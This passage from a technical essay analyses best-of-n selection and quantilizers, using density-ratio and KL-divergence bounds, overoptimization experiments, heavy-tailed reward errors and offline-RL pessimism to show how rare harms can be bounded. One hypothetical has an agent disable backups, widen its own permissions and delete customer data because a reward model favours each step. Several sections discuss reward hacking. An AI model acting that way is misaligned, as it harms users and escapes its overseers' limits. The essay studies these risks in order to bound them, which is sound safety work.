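Even if the base distribution is safe enough, a developer has to show that it is. If one response in a million were harmful, N sampled responses would all be harmless with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, which falls to 5% at N ≈ 3.0 million. Certifying a harmful-response rate below one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million samples if none are harmful, and about 4.7 million if one is.

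These samples can come from different prompts. If we draw three million prompts at random from real traffic and sample one response to each, we can certify the average rate over that traffic, and the 64-fold limit also applies to this average. The certification no longer applies if the traffic changes.

If three million samples from the base model contain no harmful outputs, the bound limits best-of-64 to 64 harmful outputs in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 64 times as many clean samples, or 192 million. Testing best-of-64 directly to the same limit would take three million outputs, each chosen from 64 draws, which is also 192 million draws. So the bound saves no generation, and it requires someone to judge all 192 million responses instead of three million. However, one test of the base model covers every reward model the developer might use later.

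In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate rare harm from far fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A response that the unsafe version produces a thousand times as often as the original therefore gets a weight of one thousandth. This weighting, called importance sampling, gives estimates that are correct on average.

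Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 random samples per question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate near one in ten thousand from 500 samples.

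That is still a hundred times more common than the harm in the running example. The method also estimates much lower rates, but 10,000 brute-force samples are too few to confirm them. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce, most estimates will be too low, even though their average over many repetitions is right. The method needs access to the model's weights and an accurate judge of harm. The tests covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

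A more basic difficulty is that the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully 0.93 times in a million. For the paraphrase "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" the estimate was 19%. With the first wording, the bound limits the chance of a harmful answer from best-of-64 to 60 in a million. It gives no useful limit for the second, because at least one of the 64 candidates is almost certain to be harmful.

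They found that estimates for a sample of questions could predict the worst rate among unseen questions of the same kind. This helps a developer who knows what users will ask, but it helps less if users are searching for a wording that works.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, which is the range we need. Its models have only one to four layers, and the rare event is that a random input makes the model output a particular token. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. An earlier method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probability.

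Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance equals six successive one-in-ten chances. It was less biased than the earlier method, but the earlier one scored better when the evaluation heavily penalized underestimates. For the quantilizer bound, I would choose the method that overestimates, because an estimate that is too low also makes the 64-fold limit too low. Parulekar and Liu's method can be biased in either direction because it relies on a fitted approximation of the activations.

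*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to the same purpose. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories. None of this work yet certifies a one-in-a-million rate of harm in a large deployed model.

### Two hundred selections in a row

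An agent may choose its next action hundreds of times during a task, using best-of-64 each time. If the base rate of harm is at most one in a million at every step, the total risk over 200 steps is at most 200 × 64 in a million, or about 1.3%. This limit grows only linearly with the number of steps, which may be tolerable for some tasks.

But the base rate has to stay that low in every state the agent reaches, and selection changes which states it reaches. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's data only if it turns off the backups, then gives itself wider permissions, and then runs a clean-up script. Each action has a 1% probability under the base distribution when the agent reaches that step, so the base model does all three in one run in a million. Now suppose the reward model ranks each of them above every alternative, perhaps because each seems to speed up the work. Best-of-64 then takes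 each action with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, and all three in 11% of runs.

Each selection stayed within the 64-fold limit, but the limits multiplied, so the whole sequence could become up to 64³ = 262,144 times as likely. It actually became about 107,000 times as likely. Over 200 steps the limit is 64²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, which is too large to constrain the agent in practice. The linear calculation failed because the base rate of harm is 1% once the agent has taken the first two actions, instead of one in a million. MIRI mentions poor behaviour in repeated games as a known weakness of quantilizers.

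Testing the base model on its own runs would almost never reveal this problem. A better test is to run the agent with selection switched on and, at each step, draw one extra response from the base model without carrying it out. The agent reaches the dangerous state in 23% of runs. In that state, 1% of the extra draws are harmful, so a harmful draw appears about once in 440 runs. Multiplying that rate by 64 gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of runs in which the agent causes harm, close to the true 11%. The bound remains valid over many steps if we average the base model's rate of harm over the states that the selecting agent visits.

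The alternative is to select only once, among whole trajectories. The agent completes the task 64 times, and the reward model picks the best attempt. The limit of 64 then applies to any sequence of actions, so the destructive sequence occurs in at most 64 runs in a million. This takes the same amount of generation as choosing among 64 actions at each step, but it needs 64 separate copies of the environment. If the agent were working on a live database, discarding the other 63 attempts would not undo their changes.

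Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers to consider the total KL divergence over an episode when training, instead of the amount per token. When they made their teaching conversations longer without raising the limit on total divergence, the divergence per token fell but the share of empty replies did not. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched into silence, and staying silent after that added almost none.

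Quantilizing over long-run outcomes can also help when random actions are dangerous. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe one state with a real reward just under 1 and another whose reward appears to be 1 but is really 0. One action leads to the first state and many lead to the second, so agents that choose actions partly at random spend almost all their time in the second. A quantilizer that chooses evenly between the two states spends half its time in each, which halves the loss. But the general version of their agent needs so much data, memory and computation that they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

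### Capability and closeness to the base distribution

The proof that bounds the probability of harm also bounds the probability of success. If the base model completes a task with probability s, a method whose largest density ratio is R completes it with probability at most R·s. Raising a 1% success rate to 50% therefore requires an R of at least 50. At R = 50, the probability of a harm can also rise from one in a million to 50 in a million, which might be a reasonable trade for the higher success rate.

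Long tasks are much less favourable. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about seven times in ten billion runs. Choosing the best of 64 whole trajectories raises this to at most 45 in a billion, which is still too low to be useful. Choosing among 64 candidates at every step, with an accurate reward model, makes success practically certain, but only because the density ratios multiply across steps. Any method that succeeds half the time must make successful trajectories about 700 million times as likely, on average. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, multiplying that chance by 700 million gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

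The bound is therefore useful only when the base model already succeeds far more often than it causes harm. Better training can widen that gap without any selection, and Jermyn suspects that quantilizing a model cannot compete with using a bigger one trained for longer. That would strengthen the case for light selection from a strong base model, provided someone has measured how often the stronger model causes harm.

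## The KL formula for best-of-n and what it limits

Papers on best-of-n usually measure how far selection moves a model's outputs by the KL divergence from the base distribution, because a simple formula gives it from n alone. For best-of-64, the formula gives 3.17 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that risk-management teams could use the formula to guarantee that a deployed model stays close to a safe one. A KL limit restricts the loss of average quality if the reward model's errors have light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. But it gives little protection against rare harm. If harmful outputs start at one in a million, a limit of 3.17 nats would by itself allow them to reach 27% of answers, whereas the density ratio shows that best-of-64 can't raise them above 0.0064%.

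### Deriving the formula

Suppose that every response is so improbable that the same one never turns up twice among the candidates. A response at proxy quantile F then has a density ratio of nFⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over selected responses, and the quantiles of those responses have the same density, nFⁿ⁻¹. So

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nF^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nF^{n-1}\right)dF = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nF^{n-1}\ln F\,dF.$$

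Integrating by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The second subtracts almost one nat, because most selected responses have a ratio below the largest.

| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.17 |
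| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.00 |

Going from 64 candidates to 60,000 multiplies the largest density ratio by more than 900, but the KL divergence only by about three.

### Repeated responses lower the true value

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. Their example is a model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better response rises from 1/2 towards 1. Because it can at most double, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

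The formula also overstates the KL divergence in the earlier example with three responses. The exact value is 0.52 nats for best-of-4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 2.29 nats for best-of-64, where the formula gives 3.17. The exact value cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, for any n, because the top-scoring response has a base probability of 0.1.

The formula can't be too low. To see why, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per response, in increasing order of proxy reward, with each segment as long as the response's base probability. Drawing a response is then the same as drawing a random number from the interval and noting which segment it lands in, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. The formula is the exact KL divergence for that largest number. Noting only the segment discards the number's position inside it, and discarding information never raises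 a KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the bound with a version of this argument that also covers ties between different responses, if they are broken purely at random.

The formula's error depends on how often responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base model are identical. This bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n candidates, so a developer can estimate it by counting duplicates. If there is on average one matching pair per hundred batches of 64, the formula is at most 0.04 nats too high.

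Long answers rarely repeat, but short ones do. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates. For these cases they propose an estimate based on ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-n actually returned. A simple version averages

$$\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon},$$

which compares the chance that n draws contain the response with the chance that one draw produces it. This can overshoot by nearly a nat. Their refined version followed the exact value closely in their examples, although they only conjecture that it never underestimates on average.

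An upper bound is suitable for a safety guarantee because it can overstate the KL divergence but not understate it. For the same reason, earlier plots of reward against KL divergence never made best-of-n look better than it is, and sometimes made it look worse.

### Other measures of distance

Mroueh extends the bound to other ways of comparing two distributions. Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of responses, is at most 0.92 for best-of-64. The chi-squared divergence is the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, averaged over the base distribution. It is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 31.3 for best-of-64.

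The Rényi divergences are a family with a parameter α, for which Mroueh's bound is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\frac{n^{\alpha}}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

This formula becomes the KL formula as α approaches 1, and tends to ln n, the logarithm of the largest density ratio, as α grows. A higher α gives more weight to the responses whose probability rises most, which are the ones that matter if the harm is rare.

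Mroueh also states a corollary that best-of-n is a "safer policy" than the base model, meaning that the average reward over the worst 1% of outcomes, or any other worst fraction, is at least as high after selection as before. This follows because taking the best of n draws never lowers any quantile of the reward. But the corollary covers only the proxy reward used for selection, so it offers no reassurance about errors in that reward. Suppose that one output in a million from the base model is harmful, that harmful outputs have a true reward of −1 and all others have 0, and that the reward model ranks the harmful ones highest. The true reward over the worst one in 10,000 outcomes then averages −0.01 under the base model and −0.64 under best-of-64.

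### Win rate for a given KL divergence

Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against a fresh draw from the base model if there are no ties, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate. With two equally likely responses, for example, it never exceeds 75%.

Gui and colleagues derive the distribution that reaches a given win rate against the base model with the smallest KL divergence. This win rate is the average proxy quantile F of the selected responses, so the problem is the same as KL-constrained training with F as the reward. The solution gives each response a density ratio proportional to e^{cF}, where c sets the strength of selection. We can use their expressions for win rate and KL divergence to compare three methods that all have a win rate of 64/65.

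| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for KL | 3.1744 | 65 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.1745 | 64 |
| Quantilizer with q = 2/65 | 3.48 | 32.5 |

Best-of-64 has almost exactly the smallest KL divergence possible for its win rate. Smaller values of n do slightly worse. For example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, while the smallest possible for its win rate is 0.617.

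Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with the quantilizer built by rejection sampling, which they call rewind-and-repeat. Its KL divergence is ln(1/q). They conclude that best-of-n offers the better trade-off, which is correct for KL divergence. But the quantilizer does better on the largest density ratio, so it is the better choice for a developer who mainly fears a rare, severe harm.

Gui and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for unwanted side effects. In a dialogue experiment with n = 8, best-of-n had a high win rate while barely changing the length of responses, whereas other methods changed it more to reach a similar win rate. This is good evidence that best-of-n changes ordinary features of the text very little, but a change in one output per million would not show up in average length.

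In these theorems, a response wins if the reward model scores it higher. In the example about the price of pens, the wrong but well-formatted answer D therefore wins against both correct ones. Sriraman and Block analyze win rate while allowing for errors in the learned reward model, and find that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking. They propose a variant that provably removes reward hacking and keeps the optimal win rate.

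### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as the KL divergence grows. Collecting human judgements for so many selected answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth of the labels for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used best-of-n to select responses from a GPT-3 model by proxy score, and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

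With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the average gain in gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gain peaked at 19 candidates (2 nats), best-of-n with about 8,100 candidates (8 nats) would be no better than a single draw.

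The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and β was lower for larger models. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to random noise in the scores, because selecting for high scores favours noise as well as quality.

They chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the result at n = 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They extrapolated less far than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

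The curve describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning and found a different curve, d(α − β ln d). Both the improvement and the later decline needed far more KL divergence than with best-of-n, so they reject KL divergence as a common measure of how strongly different methods optimize. They point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without affecting either score. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL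 divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to training did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and had an effect similar to stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The rise and fall has since appeared with newer models, including in Yu and colleagues' GSM8K results. Gao and colleagues used the formula to calculate the horizontal positions in the 2022 best-of-n plots, so those positions are now known to be upper bounds.

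Later work also studies soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^{βr}, where r is the candidate's proxy reward and β now sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds how far the result is from the ideal solution to KL-constrained training. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

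Their analysis replaces each score with its quantile, so that r runs from 0 to 1, and bounds the KL divergence by ln(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^{−β})). The quantity inside the logarithm also caps the density ratio. With n = 64 and β = 2, the cap falls from 64 to 6.7, but the win rate falls to about 65%. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 67% and a cap of 2, and it generates one thirty-second as many samples. At least by these measures, reducing n seems the better first step for a developer who wants lighter selection.

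### Average quality when errors have light tails

A KL limit can guarantee something about average quality if we know enough about the reward model's errors. Let e be the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, and assume that under the base distribution the tails of e are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any λ > 0, a standard inequality for KL divergence then gives

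$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e]\right) \le \mathrm{KL} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Mroueh applies this inequality to the reward itself, which explains why the gain in reward grows no faster than the square root of KL divergence. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, best-of-64 can raise the average score by at most 2.52, and it actually raises it by 2.34. No algorithm could exceed this limit at the same KL divergence, though a base model with a longer upper tail of rewards would have a higher limit.

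Applying the inequality to the error gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If σ is 0.5, best-of-64 raises the average error by at most 1.26, so it raises the average true reward by at least 2.34 − 1.26 = 1.08. This bound holds even if the error depends on the true reward. If the two are independent and normal, the gain in true reward is 1.76, because true reward then accounts for three quarters of the variance in the scores.

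This guarantee is informative at a realistic n, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization, because the true reward could still peak at a smaller n and then fall towards the guaranteed level. The guarantee's premise is also hard to check. A developer can estimate σ from labelled responses, but very rare errors are as hard to measure as very rare harms.

If gold scores have light tails under the base distribution, the same inequality implies that the average gold score can fall at most in proportion to d. The fitted 2022 curve eventually falls in proportion to d², so it must become inaccurate once d is large enough. Gao and colleagues describe the loss as unbounded in the limit of optimization, but with light-tailed gold scores the loss is bounded at any finite KL divergence.

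Mroueh also considers the stricter assumption that every response's proxy reward is within ε of its true reward. The loss from errors is then at most 2ε times the total variation distance, or 1.84ε for best-of-64. This bound needs no assumption about tails, but nobody can measure the largest error over all possible responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit does not bound the average error when the error is heavy-tailed. For any such error, some policy has an average error as large as we like and a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as we like.

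The construction makes a very large error slightly more common. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1, so the average error is 2. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses adds about 20 to the average error, at a KL divergence of only 0.011 nats. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. Raising their rate to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. We can repeat this with ever larger errors and ever smaller KL divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^{−t}, which is a light tail, raising the rate of errors above 10,000 to one in a thousand would take about 10 nats.

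This construction multiplies the probability of the worst responses by 100,000 or more. Best-of-64 can multiply it by at most 64, so the average error in this example can't exceed 128. If the reward model's error alone determined the ranking, the winner's average error would be about 14. Best-of-64 is therefore much safer than its KL divergence implies.

Heavy-tailed errors still cause a different problem for best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues also study selection above a score threshold, as in a quantilizer, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, a very high score is most likely due to a huge error, so the average true reward returns to that of the base model as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, the average true reward rises without limit, provided that the true reward has no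 maximum.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. If a reward model overrates confident falsehoods, its errors correlate with low true reward, so selection could lower the average true reward below that of a single draw.

They also looked for heavy tails in practice. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, it was less clear whether the scores were heavy-tailed. They then searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the average response. It was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

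These results suggest that the errors have light tails, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. But 16,000 samples contain very few responses from the far tail, and Kwa and colleagues did not search every possible string. The evidence therefore makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a KL limit preserves average quality with these reward models.

### The one-in-a-million harm

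Even the lightest error tails do not make a KL limit useful against rare harm. If the cost is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, no error in the cost can exceed 1, so there is no heavy tail. Harmful outputs can still become common under the KL limit.

In the running example, suppose all we know about the selected distribution is that its KL divergence is at most 3.1745 nats, the value for best-of-64. We can sort the responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging responses into groups never raises the KL divergence, so if P is the new probability of harm,

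$$P\ln\frac{P}{10^{-6}} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-10^{-6}} \le 3.1745.$$

The largest P that satisfies this is about 0.272. At that value the harmful group contributes 0.272 × ln 272,000 = 3.404 nats and the harmless group contributes 0.728 × ln 0.728 = −0.231 nats, for a total of 3.173. A distribution can reach this limit by making every harmful output 272,000 times as likely and reducing the probability of every other output by 27.2%, so no argument from KL divergence alone could lower the figure.

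The density ratio, by contrast, limits P to at most 64 in a million. Over a billion requests, the KL limit allows 272 million harmful outputs, while the density ratio allows at most 64,000. Some of the limits derived from Mroueh's other bounds fall between these two, and others fall outside that range.

| What we know about best-of-64 | Value | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | at most 0.92 | 92% |
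| KL divergence | at most 3.17 nats | 27% |
| Chi-squared divergence | at most 31.3 | 0.56% |
| Largest density ratio | at most 64 | 0.0064% |

The chi-squared figure is far better than the KL one, which is one attraction of the training methods that penalize chi-squared divergence.

The KL limit is weak because almost all of the 3.17 nats come from ordinary responses. If the reward model ranks the harmful outputs highest, they contribute 0.000064 × ln 64, or 0.00027 nats, less than 0.01% of the total. We can't tell from the formula whether the other 3.17 nats came from slightly better answers or from something dangerous.

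A smaller n doesn't solve the problem. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, which would still allow harm in up to 2.1% of answers, while the density ratio limits it to 0.0002%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.0064% from KL divergence alone would require a limit of about 0.0002 nats, roughly a thousandth of the value for best-of-2.

For best-of-n, a developer can use the density ratio with no extra work. The weakness matters more for a model trained to imitate best-of-64, or trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because neither method caps the density ratio. Suppose such a model produces the harmful output once in 10,000 answers, a hundred times the base rate. This adds only about 0.0004 nats to its KL divergence, so a developer who measured 3.17 nats could not detect the increase.

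## Pessimism, coverage and the regret of best-of-n

The KL divergence of best-of-64 is about 3.17 nats whether the reward model is excellent or useless, so it doesn't measure how good the selected answers are. Theorems from offline reinforcement learning account for the reward model's accuracy. If its root-mean-square error over the base distribution is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on the outputs of best-of-64 is at most 0.28. For best-of-512 the limit is 0.80. The standard remedy in that field is pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for error before choosing, and best-of-n does not do this. Huang and colleagues designed a variant that does, and its guarantee does not worsen as n grows, but best-of-n with a well-chosen n has done about as well in practice. Neither method's regret bound provides much information about rare harm.

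### Choosing from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning learns how to act from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives health records and logs of human driving as examples, since experiments on patients or in traffic can be costly and risky. Selecting a response with a trained reward model is a similar problem. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the reward model's training data are the records. Nobody supplies new labels during selection, so the reward model's errors go uncorrected.

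The highest estimate is often an overestimate. Suppose a hospital has records on 21 treatments. One treatment has 400 patients and a true average benefit of 0.5. The other twenty have one patient each and no benefit on average. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the first treatment is accurate to about 0.05, while each of the others is typically off by about 1. The highest of those twenty results will be 1.87 on average. A hospital that picks the treatment with the highest average result will therefore pick a useless one more than 99.9% of the time.

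Each of the 21 estimates is unbiased, but using the same noisy estimates both to choose a treatment and to judge it creates a problem that Jin and colleagues call a spurious correlation.

Now suppose the hospital subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, which is 0.15 for the well-tested treatment and 3 for each of the others. The well-tested treatment then scores about 0.35. To beat it, one of the others would need an estimate above 3.35 before the subtraction, and the chance that any of the twenty does is below 1%.

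### The pessimism theorem

Let r̂(y) be the estimated reward of an action y, r(y) its true reward, and Γ(y) the penalty. The theorem's premise is that the penalty is large enough, so that r̂(y) is within Γ(y) of r(y) for every y. The pessimistic choice ŷ is the action with the highest value of r̂ − Γ. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and π\* is whatever policy we want to compare with. Then

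$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y)-\Gamma(\hat y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r-\Gamma] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma].$$

The first and last steps follow from the premise, and the middle one holds because ŷ has the highest penalized score. The regret, or shortfall in expected true reward against π\*, is therefore at most twice the average penalty under π\*. Jin and colleagues prove this for sequences of decisions, where the penalties add up across decisions.

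In the hospital example, all 21 estimates lie within three standard errors of the truth with probability 94%, and the regret against the best treatment is then at most 0.30. The large penalties on the other treatments do not appear in the bound, so good data on the good treatments is enough to keep the regret small, even with very little data on the bad ones.

Jin and colleagues also construct a penalty that satisfies the premise when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They prove that no method can do better, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Reward models for text come with no such penalty. The premise must hold for every possible response, including those nobody has labelled, but developers can measure only an average error.

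### What reward errors cost best-of-n

Best-of-n ranks its candidates by r̂ alone. Its only restraint is that its density ratio cannot exceed n.

We can work out how much protection that gives. Let Δ(y) be the size of the reward model's error on y, and let ε be its root-mean-square value over the base distribution. If w(y) is the density ratio after selection, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

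$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w\Delta]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w^2]}\;\varepsilon.$$

For best-of-n, w is nFⁿ⁻¹ at proxy quantile F, and the average of its square is

$$\int_0^1 n^2F^{2n-2}\,dF=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

The average error after selection is therefore at most εn/√(2n − 1). For ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.28 at n = 64 and 0.80 at n = 512. For large n, quadrupling n doubles the bound. Repeated responses can only lower it. Huang and colleagues use only the fact that the density ratio is at most n, which gives the simpler but larger bound ε√n.

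A reward model that looks accurate can reach the bound. Suppose it overrates responses by 0.56 at the top of its ranking, 0.30 at the 99th percentile and 0.02 at the 95th, following the curve 0.56F⁶³. Its average error over the base distribution is 0.009 and its root-mean-square error is 0.05, but its average error on the outputs of best-of-64 is 0.28. At n = 512 the worst case would require errors above 1, but ruling those out lowers the bound only from 0.80 to 0.77.

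Under the stronger assumption that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, the KL argument gives a smaller limit on the increase in average error, 0.13 for best-of-64. Aminian and colleagues derive a regret bound for best-of-n that grows with the reward model's largest error on any response, which nobody can measure.

### Coverage

Low error is not enough, because best-of-n can only return what the base model produces. Coverage describes how much probability the base distribution gives to the responses of a good policy. Huang and colleagues measure it by

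$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{P(y)}\right],$$

which is the density ratio of the comparison policy π\*, averaged over that policy's own responses. A high value means poor coverage. If the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and π\* gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, every correct answer has a density ratio of 20 and C is 20.

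A stricter measure, uniform coverage, takes the largest density ratio instead of the average. The two agree in this example but can differ greatly. Huang and colleagues describe a set of responses in which each is a quarter as likely as the one before under the base model, but half as likely under π\*. The density ratio therefore doubles with each response. If the doubling stops after twenty responses, the average ratio is about 7.7 and the largest is over a million.

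In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) describe the largest ratio as roughly the number of draws needed before a high reward turns up by chance. They study learners that can request true rewards while learning. Clever exploration can reduce how many rewards these learners need to request, but the number of draws from the model must still grow with this ratio, up to a limit set by the KL penalty in their objective.

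*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that, for best-of-n with an exact reward, 2M ln(1/δ) draws are enough to bring the expected reward within δ of that of π\* if all the density ratios of π\* lie below M. With M = 20 and δ = 0.01, this is about 184 draws, though about half as many (90) would be enough in the 5% example. Any responses of π\* with ratios above M add their total probability under π\* to the shortfall.

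### Why n both helps and harms

We can combine coverage and error in the 5% example, again with ε = 0.05. At least one of the n candidates is correct with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A selector that recognized correct answers would return one whenever the candidates included one. Its correct answers would follow π\*, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the reward model's average error on them would be at most ε√C, or about 0.22. The selector's average proxy reward would be at least (1 − 0.95ⁿ)(1 − 0.22). Best-of-n takes the highest proxy reward among the same candidates, so its average proxy reward is at least as high. Subtracting a bound on the reward model's average error on the answers best-of-n selects gives a lower bound on its accuracy.

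| n | Chance of a correct candidate | Largest average error after selection | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.14 | 29% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.28 | 46% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 0.57 | 21% |
| 512 | nearly 100% | 0.80 | none |

The guarantee peaks at 47% with n = 55. With a smaller n, best-of-n often has no correct answer to choose, while a larger n brings in more responses that the reward model may badly overrate. Huang and colleagues also find that n, the only setting available, has to be large to find good responses and small to keep out errors.

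Their proof uses the same approach with a more general imaginary selector. For rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, they obtain these results.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Any method, worst case | at least ε√C |
| Best-of-n | at most C/n + ε√n |
| Best-of-n with the best n | at most (Cε²)^(1/3) |
| Best-of-n with the best n, where C∞ is the largest density ratio of π\* | at most ε√C∞ |

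The lower bound in the first row has a constant of 1/4. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, for example, any algorithm has a regret of at least 0.125 in some case. The proof lets an adversary choose the true reward after seeing the algorithm's output distribution. If the algorithm has moved far from the base distribution, the adversary makes the base distribution the better policy. If it has stayed close, the adversary rewards a policy further away. Both true rewards are within the reward model's known error, so the algorithm cannot use the reward model to tell which case applies.

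Best-of-n can fall short of this ideal even with the best n. Its regret can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal is of order ε. Reducing the reward model's error to an eighth of its size would improve the guarantee for best-of-n by a factor of four instead of eight.

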